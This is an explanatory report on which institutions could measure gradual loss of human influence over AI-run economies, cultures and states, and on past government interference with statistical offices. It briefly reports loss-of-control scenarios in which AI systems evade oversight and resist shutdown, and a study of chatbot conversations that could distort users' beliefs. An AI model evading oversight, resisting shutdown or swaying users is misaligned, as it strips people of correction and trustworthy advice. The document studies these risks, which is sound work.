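# Which institutions could monitor and report on human influence over AI-run systems

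## What would be monitored, and what does a monitor need?

Human influence over a large system, such as an economy, a state or a public service, is people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse what the system does. People exercise it when they vote, strike, appeal against official decisions or choose which companies to buy from. Gradual disempowerment is a slow loss of that influence as AI systems replace people in the roles that gave them influence. There may be no single event that marks the loss, so someone would have to look for it deliberately.

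A monitor is a body that regularly collects evidence on a subject, assesses it and publishes the result. Candidates for monitoring human influence over AI-run systems include national statistical offices, public auditors, AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI models), the European Union's AI Office, the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries that compiles comparative data), United Nations bodies, financial bodies and university researchers. Governments could also create a new body.

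### The argument for gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well, but that nothing guarantees this. These systems serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, through elections or consumer boycotts, and partly because the systems need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more than the steering, and that it goes unnoticed because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

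Their economic case rests on two figures for the United States. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. People have money to spend mainly because others pay for their work. If AI systems did most of that work more cheaply, wages would dwindle and producers would have less reason to care what households want. Similarly, a government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to educate and listen to them, whereas rentier states, which rely on income such as oil revenue, depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded by AI profits to resemble the rentier states. It would also have fewer human soldiers and officials who could refuse an order. Harmful beliefs and customs have so far needed human communities to carry them, and those that ruined their communities tended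 to die out. AI systems that create and spread culture would weaken that limit.

Human influence can decline even if no AI system seeks power. A firm that insists on human sign-off loses ground to a competitor that does not, and states face the same pressure from their rivals. People also can't count on one system, such as the state, to correct another, such as the economy. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every household an income, the households can eat, but they now depend on a state that no longer needs them for revenue.

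Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may stay prosperous or grow richer while their part in decisions shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure even basic necessities. The relative kind is milder but would be harder to detect in official statistics, because growth, tax revenue and crime rates could all look good while it happened.

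### How far the risk is in dispute

This argument is about the future, and people who take AI risk seriously disagree about how strong it is. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the problem as potentially very important but the likelihood of the various scenarios as very uncertain. One reason it gives for doubt is that advanced AI might itself help people manage the transition.

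*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, gives a more detailed objection. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Most of humanity might lose influence this way, but a few would gain it. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI that reliably does what its users intend, is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from AI that pursues unintended goals. A monitor would therefore also need to measure how influence is distributed among people, because figures that only divide it between humans and machines would miss a transfer from many people to a few. The notes also argue for waiting, because people will understand and respond to a gradual problem better once it has begun, but waiting only works if somebody is measuring the problem.

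Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out resistance and conflict. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, offers the reassurance that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept that elections may continue, but worry that politicians will come to rely on AI systems to advise on legislation, draft it and explain what the law is, so that votes change less. Since checking that elections still take place would not settle this, a monitor would need evidence on whether their results still alter what governments do, and on whether public resistance has any effect.

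### What the metrics would count

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three systems:

- **Economy:** labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a category separate from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make; the scale of AI spending without supervision; and the distribution of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries.
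- **Culture:** the proportion of widely consumed content that people, as opposed to AI systems, primarily create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI systems are; and changes in the way culture spreads. They add tests of AI models' ability to sway emotions, write persuasively and create ideologies, and closer monitoring of the influence that deployed systems have on users.
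- **Politics:** the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can understand it; the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and the security services; and the effectiveness of traditional democratic mechanisms in influencing outcomes.

They want similar measures for research and education, along with early warnings of harmful feedback between the systems, for example through AI's part in lobbying. They don't name an institution to collect any of this. Some of the measures are much closer to usable than others. Labour's share of GDP is a familiar statistic, but to measure the fraction of major corporate decisions made by AI systems, somebody would first have to define a major decision and then say when an AI system has made it and when it has only advised.

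Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, a workshop paper, turns part of the cultural list into a formula. The proposed index for a country is a weighted sum:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

The index is a weighted average of four components. The weights add up to one, and standing citizens' assemblies would help set them. Production is the share of widely consumed works created primarily by people, and selection is the share of distribution decisions made by people. Participation compares contact among people with contact between people and AI systems. Diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of the country's human culture. Averaging can hide a large fall in one component. With equal weights, a 40-point fall in one component lowers the index by only 10 points.

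### Adoption is not the same as loss of influence

Most of these measures record how much AI systems do, which doesn't establish whether people can still get what they want from the system. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a short online post, gives the example of programmers who let AI write all their code. They have not necessarily lost anything important, and many people would call the change a gain. Kulveit and colleagues themselves list how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement as an open research question.

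*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that extensive delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and the practical options for contesting or replacing the systems disappear. For example, two benefits offices might each use software to decide 90% of claims. In one, a claimant can reach an official with the time and authority to overturn a decision, and the office could go back to manual processing within weeks. In the other, the same software handles the appeals, and the staff who knew the rules have left. The adoption figure is the same for both offices, so a monitor would also need to check whether people can still contest or replace the software.

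Real usage data are also ambiguous about how much control people keep. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied how people supervise its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without approving its steps in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, which suggests that they had moved from checking every step to stepping in when something looked wrong. The Decoder plays down the increase in interruptions. A monitor with only the approval figures would see an apparent loss of control and miss the interruptions that may offset it.

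*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) tracks the extent of automation in AI research separately from the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that the work needs and the oversight that people achieve. Automation can narrow this gap by freeing researchers' time and leaving detailed logs to inspect. It can also widen the gap by producing more work to review and leaving fewer people who know the code well.

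Asking people whether they feel in control would help, but their answers need careful interpretation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate data from users who had submitted feedback, however, conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. The study concerns individuals and their chats, so it cannot show whether a state or an economy has slipped from human influence, but it does give a reason not to treat satisfaction as proof that nothing is wrong. Sahoo raises a related concern about whole societies, that because culture shapes what people want, they may not experience a cultural loss as a loss.

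The post on measuring disempowerment suggests supplementing adoption figures with interviews, checks on how well people can predict what a system will do, and deliberately wrong cases that test whether human reviewers catch errors. Figures on how often people overrule a system, and on how difficult or expensive it would be to stop using it, would reflect influence as defined here even more closely.

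### Four tests for a monitor

A monitor needs a **mandate**, meaning a law or official decision that charges it with examining the subject. Gradual disempowerment fits badly into existing mandates because it does not happen in any one place. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity as a whole has no defined seat of authority, and control at that scale can be lost through many local delegations, each of them often rational. A labour ministry may follow jobs and a court service may follow its own software, with nobody responsible for tracking the combined effect. A mandate's wording also affects which cases it covers. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, covers loss of control, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes the scenarios as ones in which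 systems evade oversight and resist shutdown. A mandate in those terms would not clearly cover a ministry whose software does exactly what officials asked while citizens lose the means to challenge it.

**Independence** means that a body's staff, budget, methods and publications are protected from those it reports on. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) offers a partial model. It states that the nations at the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley, in Britain, mandated the report series, but that the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. Other protections are also needed, since a body that controls its text could still lose its funding. The problem is greater for a monitor of human influence, because it would have to report on governments' own use of AI.

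**Data powers** are the legal ability to obtain information from those unwilling to share it. Firms hold the records of their AI systems' decisions and spending, and security services keep theirs secret. Sharma and McCain could study Claude conversations because they worked at Anthropic. An outside body would need the company's consent or a law requiring the company to give it access.

The last test is the **route to action**, meaning whether anyone must act once the report is out. Reports vary widely in how strongly they compel a response.

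| Degree of force | What follows the report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Nobody has to do anything | The International AI Safety Report |
| Presentation to a parliament | Legislators receive it and can question ministers | The head of Britain's National Audit Office reports to the House of Commons |
| Duty to respond | The government must answer, usually by a deadline | The British government must answer the Climate Change Committee's progress reports |
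| Comply or explain | The addressee must follow a recommendation or give reasons for not doing so | Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches over financial stability |
| Power to direct | The addressee must obey | The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can order regulators to limit risky mortgage lending |

Giving a measurement more force is not always better, because a bad measurement then does more harm. Sahoo proposes quarterly reporting for AI systems with a large cultural reach, and a compulsory regulatory review whenever a component of the index falls by more than a set number of points within a year. The companies that deploy the systems would carry the burden of proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) urges caution about treating indicators as trip wires that automatically set off a response. That advice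 concerns measures of what AI can do, but it applies even more strongly to measures of human influence, because researchers have yet to agree on what a fall in the number would mean.

### Collecting, assessing and reporting

Separate bodies can collect data, assess them and report the results to people who can act. Legal powers matter most to the body that collects, while the one that assesses needs expertise and freedom from pressure. The body that reports needs an audience with some obligation to listen. The International AI Safety Report shows that assessment can be done separately. Its experts synthesise existing evidence and make no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) explains.

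Chan and colleagues propose splitting up the work of collecting data on AI research. Companies would track how their researchers spend their time and what their AI systems have permission to do. Governments would set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals, on matters such as the use of AI in high-stakes decisions. Outside groups would estimate what they can from public sources, such as researcher headcount. The weakness of any such split is that whoever assesses the data has to rely on the collector's definitions. A company that counts its own high-stakes decisions, for example, also decides which ones qualify. The advantage is that a body can contribute data without taking a side on whether the trend is harmful. A statistical office could count the decisions that firms leave to AI systems and let others make that judgment.

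## Could national statistical offices measure human influence?

A national statistical office produces a country's official figures on matters such as employment, prices and output. These offices already publish some of the data a monitor would need, including labour's share of GDP, and many now run surveys that measure how widely firms use AI. To measure how much people still decide, an office would have to write new questions, and the recent history of the existing ones gives some idea of how hard that is.

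### What statistical offices have that others lack

Statistical offices draw samples from a sampling frame, a list meant to cover every firm or household in the country. They compile it partly from tax and business registers that private pollsters cannot see. Defenders of the US Census Bureau's survey of AI use argue that only the government can reach a truly representative cross-section of firms, according to Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*.

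Statistical offices can also link survey answers to administrative records. On the form for the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025), single-unit firms confirm the employer identification number from their tax return. An office can use such a number to match a firm's answers to its payroll and tax records. It could then check whether firms that gave work to AI systems later employed fewer people, without relying on the firms' own account.

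Many offices have the legal power to require answers, though they don't always use it. Firms are legally required to answer the Irish Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), which covers AI. The Austrian version is voluntary, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises*. The US survey is voluntary too, although the Census Bureau makes some of its other business surveys compulsory. Offices offer confidentiality in return for answers. US law forbids the bureau from publishing anything that could identify a firm, or using the answers for any purpose except statistics. A firm might therefore tell a statistical office about a delegated decision that it would hide from a regulator.

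Finally, statistical offices repeat the same questions for years or decades, which could help them detect a loss of human influence that may be too slow to notice from one year to the next.

### What the UN principles permit

The UN's Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics set the international standard for this work. European statisticians drew them up in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them in 2014, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics*. There are ten, and five bear most directly on human influence:

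- **Principle 1** calls for impartial and useful data on the economic, demographic, social and environmental situation, as the Uganda Bureau of Statistics' *Principles of Official Statistics* sets out.
- **Principle 2** leaves the choice of methods to the statistical agencies, on strictly professional grounds.
- **Principle 4** entitles agencies to comment when others misinterpret or misuse their figures.
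- **Principle 5** lets them use both surveys and administrative records, with regard to quality, cost and the burden on respondents.
- **Principle 6** keeps individual data confidential and reserves them for statistical purposes.

People's ability to contest decisions made by software is plausibly part of a country's "social situation", so the first principle allows an office to measure it. The same principle limits what the office can do with the result. It could publish the share of loan applications that software refuses without human review, but declaring that share too high would risk its reputation for impartiality. The principles are also not legally binding, and they did not prevent the US president from dismissing the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025.

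### How a new wording broke the US series

The Census Bureau has asked American firms about AI since September 2023 in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which covers employers of every size outside farming. The bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026) describes a sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of roughly 200,000. A different panel receives the form every two weeks, so each business gets it once every 12 weeks for a year. The bureau publishes results every two weeks.

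At first the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". It chose this narrow wording to count significant uses and exclude incidental ones, such as drafting emails. By this measure, the share of firms using AI rose from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026).

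In November 2025 the bureau replaced the phrase with "in any of its business functions", which brought in marketing, accounting and administration. The reported rate immediately rose to 17.3% and stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Anyone who joined the two series would conclude that AI use had jumped by almost three-quarters in two months, when most of the jump came from the change in wording.

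No single correction can fix the break in the series, because the new wording affected some industries much more than others. According to Allen's Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), the rate rose by 7.5 percentage points in manufacturing, to about 2.6 times its old level, and by 10.6 points in professional services, to about 1.5 times its old level. A statistical office can link the old and new series by putting both wordings to comparable groups of firms for several rounds. This is worth the cost when measuring a slow trend, since a break of this size could hide several years of real change.

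Results from the old question also misled people about how far AI had spread. Mint's November 2025 article took the survey as evidence that AI use at work was weak and had recently fallen. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), by economists who study AI use in America and Europe, attributes much of the apparent weakness to the question. In European countries, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. In America, 7% of firms used AI in production in early 2025, so 34% would be expected to use it for any purpose if they followed the European pattern. Answers to the new question put the rate at only half that. The economists suspect that firms report more AI use when they see a list of specific technologies than when they answer one general question.

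The unit of measurement matters even more than the wording. Allen compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. About 18% of firms used AI, about 41% of workers used generative AI in their jobs, and about 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures are compatible because most firms are small, while large firms employ most people and use AI more. For human influence, the firm count is probably the least informative of the three, because an insurer with ten million customers counts as one firm even though it affects more people than a thousand small shops.

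### What the European and British surveys ask

Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, coordinates a yearly survey of firms with ten or more employees. The share of these firms using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. EU law fixes the survey's content in advance. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) requires member states to report 2026 data on eight kinds of AI technology, including speech recognition, text generation and machine learning for data analysis. They must also report how firms acquired their AI software and whether anyone modified it. Questions about what firms use AI for, such as logistics or accounting, are optional.

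The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks about AI in its Business Insights and Conditions Survey, which is voluntary and covers different topics in different rounds. Firms choose from a list of technologies, so the approach is closer to Eurostat's than to the main American question. The ONS can add a new subject quickly, but changing the topics makes it harder to build a long time series.

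### The missing question is who decides

The American and European forms both have questions close to the subject of control, but none about control itself. One of the eight EU categories is AI that is "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making". A lender would tick that box whether its software refuses applicants without any human involvement or prepares a summary for a loan officer who makes the decision. The Irish form defines AI systems as having "varying levels of autonomy", but it has no question about the level.

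The question closest to oversight is an optional EU item on whether firms that process personal data with AI check the results for bias. A firm that answers yes may still give the people affected no way to challenge a decision.

From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau ran a longer AI supplement that asked whether AI had performed a task previously done by an employee, and whether the number of such tasks was small, moderate or large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 66% of firms using AI used it only to assist with employees' tasks. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. These results suggest that replacement was still limited, but a count of tasks gives filing invoices the same weight as choosing whom to dismiss. Similarly, 45% of firms using AI used it in strategy and business development,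 which could mean anything from editing slides to choosing which factory to close.

A statistical office could ask about control with questions as concrete as the existing ones. It might name a few kinds of decision, such as hiring, dismissal, credit, pricing and complaints, and ask for each:

- whether an AI system's output takes effect before a person has approved it;
- roughly how often staff changed or rejected the output in the past year;
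- whether the person affected can reach an employee with the authority to reverse the decision;
- how long the firm would need to do the work without the system.

If survey answers show that staff overrule a system in 1% of cases, the system may be good or the staff may have stopped checking. A statistical office could tell which only by combining the survey with other evidence, such as tests in which reviewers receive deliberately wrong cases. A rise in the time needed to switch to working without the system would be easier to interpret, because it bears directly on whether people can take back the work they delegated.

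Surveys of firms would also miss government bodies. The American survey covers businesses, so it excludes a government office that lets software decide benefit claims. A statistical office that wanted to track political influence would have to survey public bodies or use their administrative records, for example on appeals and how many succeed.

### What stands in the way

Few firms answer the Census AI questions. An earlier analysis, *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), put the average response rate at 16%, and Bonney and colleagues report around 10% for the period of the supplement. The longer form, which the bureau estimated would take 20 minutes, may explain part of the difference. The sample is still large, at about 117,000 businesses, but firms that reply may differ from those that don't. Suppose that 20% of firms use AI, and that 12% of these reply but only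 9.5% of the others do. The overall response rate is then 10%, but AI users make up 24% of the replies. Statisticians can adjust for a firm's size and industry, which they know for every firm in the sample, but they can't adjust in the same way for AI use, which is what they are trying to find out.

Respondents may also not know the answer. Allen notes that in late 2025 about 10–11% of them told the Census Bureau they did not know whether their business used AI. Others may mistakenly answer no because, as the Economic Innovation Group points out, suppliers build AI into specialised software without the user being aware of it. On the Irish form, firms are told to disregard such embedded features when they report the AI services they buy through the cloud. A question about who decides would be even harder to answer. The manager of a small shop may know that a program sets the prices but not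 whether it follows fixed rules or a trained model. It might therefore be better to ask first whether software makes the decision, and then what kind of software it is. An office could also ask software suppliers, who know what their products decide by default.

Changing a survey is slow, even when everyone cooperates. The Census Bureau published a notice in December 2024 inviting comments on its revised *Business Trends and Outlook Survey*. The White House budget office approved the plan in May 2025, on condition that the bureau finish testing the AI questions, according to the bureau's *Non-Substantive Change Request*. Full results appeared in spring 2026, almost a year and a half after the process began. The survey covers only one country, and the bureau calls it experimental. International definitions take much longer to change. The UN published one edition of its manual for measuring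 GDP in 2008 and the next in 2025. Kulveit and colleagues propose counting AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which would need a change to definitions of that kind before countries could compare results.

Budgets and firms' patience also limit how much an office can ask, so adding a question may mean dropping another. In its notice on the revised survey, the Census Bureau estimated that businesses would spend 132,500 hours in total answering it, at an average of ten minutes a response.

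The bureau is nevertheless expanding its AI questions. In September 2026 it sought comments on a plan to repeat the supplement and move three questions into the regular survey, according to *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a summary by the training company Learn Laws. The three questions cover generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees, but not who makes decisions. Only firms that report using AI would see them, so a firm that does not know its software uses AI would not be asked.

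### Making employers report job losses

On 5 November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter, and the department would publish a report for Congress and the public, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2025). Employers would count the people they laid off because AI had replaced or automated their work, those they hired because of AI, those they retrained, and the vacancies they left open for reasons substantially related to AI, as Foley & Lardner's *Navigating Workplace AI When Federal, State Policies Clash* (2026) explains. Filings would be due 30 days after each quarter ends, according to CIO Dive. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026, and its progress since then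 is unclear.

The count of unfilled vacancies may be the most useful part for tracking a gradual loss of human influence. A firm can replace a department over ten years without dismissing anyone, by not hiring when people leave. Including federal agencies would also fill part of the gap that business surveys leave.

The main weakness is that employers would have to say why a job disappeared. A company that buys an AI system during a fall in sales, and then cuts 200 jobs, can blame either one. Its executives may blame AI to look efficient to investors, or blame sales to avoid bad publicity. Fox News notes that smaller firms might escape the rules and that the department would need strong verification to ensure accurate reports. A legal duty would increase the number of replies but would not make them candid, particularly without the confidentiality that statistical law provides.

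Job losses are also an incomplete measure of lost influence. In the Census supplement, AI had reduced employment in only 2% of firms, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. People can keep their jobs and still lose influence if their work shrinks to approving whatever the software proposes.

### Asking workers and households

Workers can describe that kind of change better than their employers can. The Census supplement found that workers sometimes used AI in their tasks even where the firm had not formally adopted it, so a survey of firms alone misses some AI use. In March 2026 a group of senators proposed adding AI questions to three US surveys, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026): the Current Population Survey (the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate), a survey of job openings and turnover, and a long-running survey that follows the same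 people over time. The proposed questions for the turnover survey cover hires, job postings, layoffs and wages, but not discretion at work.

In 2019 the EU's labour force survey included a special set of questions on whether people could influence the content and order of their tasks. A statistical office could repeat these questions and also ask whether software assigns the work, whether workers may depart from its recommendations, and what happens to those who do. The answers would describe what had already changed in people's work, unlike the ILO's and the IMF's exposure indices, which estimate the jobs that AI could affect.

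Averages from such a survey could mislead, because they exclude people who have lost their jobs. Suppose that 50 of 100 workers have wide discretion, and AI then replaces 30 of the other 50. The share of workers with wide discretion rises from 50% to 71%, although nobody has gained discretion. An office would need to publish the number of people with discretion as well as the share, or follow the same people after they leave work.

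Time-use surveys, in which people keep a diary of their day, could cover life outside work. Many already record who the person was with during each activity. Adding a code for conversations with AI systems would show whether these were replacing contact with other people, which is close to the data Sahoo's participation measure requires. Diaries are less suited to measuring control, because they would record an hour with an AI assistant the same way whether the person directed it or followed its advice. To measure control, statistical offices could use a household survey to ask people who had recently applied for a loan, a job or a benefit whether they knew who or what had decided, and whether they had managed to reach a person who could change the result.

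Household surveys also struggle to get responses. In October 2023 the ONS suspended its headline labour force estimates because too few people were taking part. A longer questionnaire could deter more people, so questions about human influence would have to compete for space with those policymakers already rely on to set interest rates and budgets.

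## What happens when governments interfere with those who publish the numbers?

A statistical office that measured human influence could embarrass the government that funds it. Governments have already punished statisticians over more familiar figures. In 2025 the US president dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the country's jobs and inflation data, after it reported weak employment numbers. Argentina's government took over its consumer price index in 2007 and published false inflation rates for years. In Greece, prosecutors pursued the chief statistician over a budget deficit figure that Eurostat had accepted as correct.

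### The United States: a dismissal and a shrinking bureau

On 1 August 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported unexpectedly slow job growth in July and large downward revisions for May and June. President Trump, without offering evidence, accused the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, of manipulating the report and dismissed her (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026). He first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A long-serving deputy ran the bureau until August 2026, when the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, by 51 to 47.

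The bureau seems to have kept publishing honest figures. The month after the dismissal, it announced that employers had created 911,000 fewer jobs than it had estimated, its largest downward revision on record, according to a Washington Post report that the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad summarised in 2026. Hours before the vote on Matsumoto, it published the biggest monthly revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, said in Straight Arrow's *Trump claims US economic data is ‘rigged’* that she and other experienced users were watching the data closely, were in touch with bureau staff, and had seen no sign of tampering.

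The bureau's capacity has suffered more visibly. Governments of both parties had underfunded it for years, and Straight Arrow describes months of deep budget and staff cuts before Matsumoto's arrival. Many experienced economists and statisticians left in 2025, and by one estimate more than a third of senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Most of the jobs advertised since then are entry-level. The BLS collected fewer consumer prices and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes because it lacked resources. During a 43-day government shutdown in autumn 2025, it could not collect the data for October's unemployment rate, leaving the first gap in the series' history. *Statistical agency staffing cuts put federal data under new scrutiny* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Bobby Scott, the senior Democrat on the House committee for education and the workforce, pressed in August 2026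 for a hearing on the staffing losses.

### Argentina: nine years of doubtful inflation figures

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In early 2007 a senior official at INDEC, the national statistics institute, refused to hand over information about the businesses whose prices it surveyed. President Néstor Kirchner ordered the official replaced, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the price index, also lost her post. She said that Guillermo Moreno, the commerce official behind the intervention, had pressed her to drop the digits after the decimal point, according to an Economist article reprinted by MercoPress (2012). If prices rise by 1.9% every month, annual inflation is about 25%, but reporting each month as 1% lowers the published annual rate to less than 13%.

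Independent inflation estimates soon diverged from the official ones. Scoop's *Cablegate*, a leaked US embassy cable, gives the figures for 2007, including one calculated by dissenting INDEC staff. Later estimates came from the data firm PriceStats and Cavallo's *Online and Official Price Indexes* (2013).

| Period | Official inflation | Independent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 8.5% | About 20% (private economists); 22–26% (dissenting INDEC staff) |
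| October 2007 to March 2011, annual average for supermarket goods | 8.4% | 20.1% (Cavallo) |
| Annual rate, early 2012 | 9.7% | 24.4% (PriceStats) |
| Total rise from the start of 2007 to early 2012 | 44% | 137% (PriceStats) |

Cavallo's evidence is the strongest because he first tested his method elsewhere. His software recorded the online prices of large supermarkets every day, and he combined them using each country's official weights wherever he could classify the products. In Chile this produced average annual inflation of 3.0%, against an official 3.2%. In Venezuela, where inflation was high, the figures were 27.4% and 29.4%. The two differed greatly only in Argentina. The gap remained when he tried a second supermarket, then only goods under price controls, then a basket of 45 foods matched to an official one. The official series closely resembled the online one with each day's inflation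 cut to a third. Cavallo infers that someone was probably altering the totals, which only a handful of people saw, and leaving the individual prices alone.

The false index also distorted other statistics. Officially, 9.9% of Argentines were in poverty in early 2011, but recalculating with Cavallo's prices gives 25.9%.

In April 2011 the government fined Bevacqua and several consultancies over the inflation estimates they had published, according to Stocker (2011). Economists received letters threatening them with prison. Seven provinces, which depended on the central government for money, announced they would stop publishing their own price figures. Cavallo could continue because he was at MIT and collected prices over the internet.

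International pressure built slowly. In July 2011 the IMF found Argentina in breach of its duty to supply accurate data. On 1 February 2013 the IMF (2013) censured Argentina and set a deadline of 29 September for correcting its inflation and GDP figures. In December the IMF (2013) noted that Argentina had not taken the required measures. After a change of government, Argentina declared a national statistical emergency in 2016 and rebuilt its price index with IMF help, and the IMF (2016) lifted the censure that November.

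In August 2024 a court convicted Moreno and Beatriz Paglieri, who had run the price index, of abuse of authority and destroying public records. It gave them suspended three-year sentences and barred them from public office for six years. In July 2026 a higher court ordered a new ruling on whether the time limit for prosecution had expired, according to Infobae's *Casación ordenó revisar la prescripción de Guillermo Moreno* (2026). In September a prosecutor took the dispute to the Supreme Court, according to Infobae's *Caso INDEC* (2026). The case is still open nearly 20 years after the takeover.

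### Greece: a prosecution for accurate figures

Greece, by contrast, punished a statistician after its numbers had become reliable. Greek governments had understated the deficit for years. In 2009 the forecast for that year's deficit rose from 3.7% of GDP in the spring to 12.5% in October, after an election. Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, took charge of a new statistical authority, ELSTAT, in August 2010. That November ELSTAT put the 2009 deficit at 15.4%. Eurostat had repeatedly attached reservations to Greek data but published this figure without any.

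Critics, including a member of ELSTAT's own board, accused Georgiou of inflating the deficit to justify the spending cuts that Greece's lenders demanded. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, and judges dropped and reopened the main case more than once before it ended in 2019. Meanwhile, an appeals court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to Eurostat without a board vote, and gave him a suspended two-year sentence. The Supreme Court upheld the ruling in 2018. Yet the European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of a statistical office solely responsible for its methods and releases, so a board vote would have been closer to political interference than what Georgiou did.

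In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Greece had denied the statistician Andreas Georgiou a fair trial, because its Supreme Court had not explained why it ignored his request to consult the EU's Court of Justice. The deficit figure still stood. But any Greek statistician who later had to publish an unwelcome number knew that accuracy and Eurostat's approval might not keep them out of court.

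### Quieter forms of interference

A government can weaken a statistic by cutting the budget, dropping a question, postponing a release, or changing or refusing to change a definition. These measures can attract much less attention than a dismissal or prosecution. A government can also redirect or dismantle the institution itself. For example, the US and Britain renamed their AI safety institutes in 2025, and Hungary stripped its fiscal council of staff and funds.

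Argentina's statistics agency, INDEC, planned to introduce an updated price index in February 2026, replacing a 2004 basket with weights from a 2017–18 spending survey. The new index gave more weight to services, and electricity, gas and transport prices had been rising fast. Days before the launch, the government postponed it indefinitely and INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned, according to MercoPress' *Argentina’s stats chief quits as Milei’s government freezes inflation index overhaul* (2026). The economy minister said that the update would make virtually no difference and should wait until inflation had fallen securely. INDEC's workers complained in August that the government had blocked the new index for 184 days, according to El Ancasti's *Trabajadores del INDEC cuestionan al Gobierno*.

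Such a delay can matter even if nobody falsifies a price. It is harder to condemn than what happened in 2007, because there can be honest reasons to postpone a new index. But the minister's explanation counts against him, because it concerned the path of inflation and not the quality of the index.

Motive is often less clear. The US Department of Agriculture ended its annual report on household food insecurity in September 2025, calling it redundant and politicised, soon after Congress had cut food assistance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* argues that such changes make it harder to assess the harm from the administration's policies. By contrast, the jobs report for January 2026 came out late because of another shutdown, as CBS News' *Jobs report this week will be delayed by government shutdown*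 (2026) explains, and nothing suggests that anyone meant to hide it. The missing unemployment rate for October 2025 is a similar case. A gap does the same damage to users who need an unbroken series, whether or not anyone intended it.

### Which safeguards held

| Safeguard | United States | Argentina | Greece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | Did not prevent the dismissal | Did not protect the officials removed in 2007 | Georgiou served five years, but the prosecution outlasted his term |
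| Release dates set in advance | Bad news came out on time, except during shutdowns | INDEC kept publishing, but the figures were false | EU deadlines for deficit data continued to apply |
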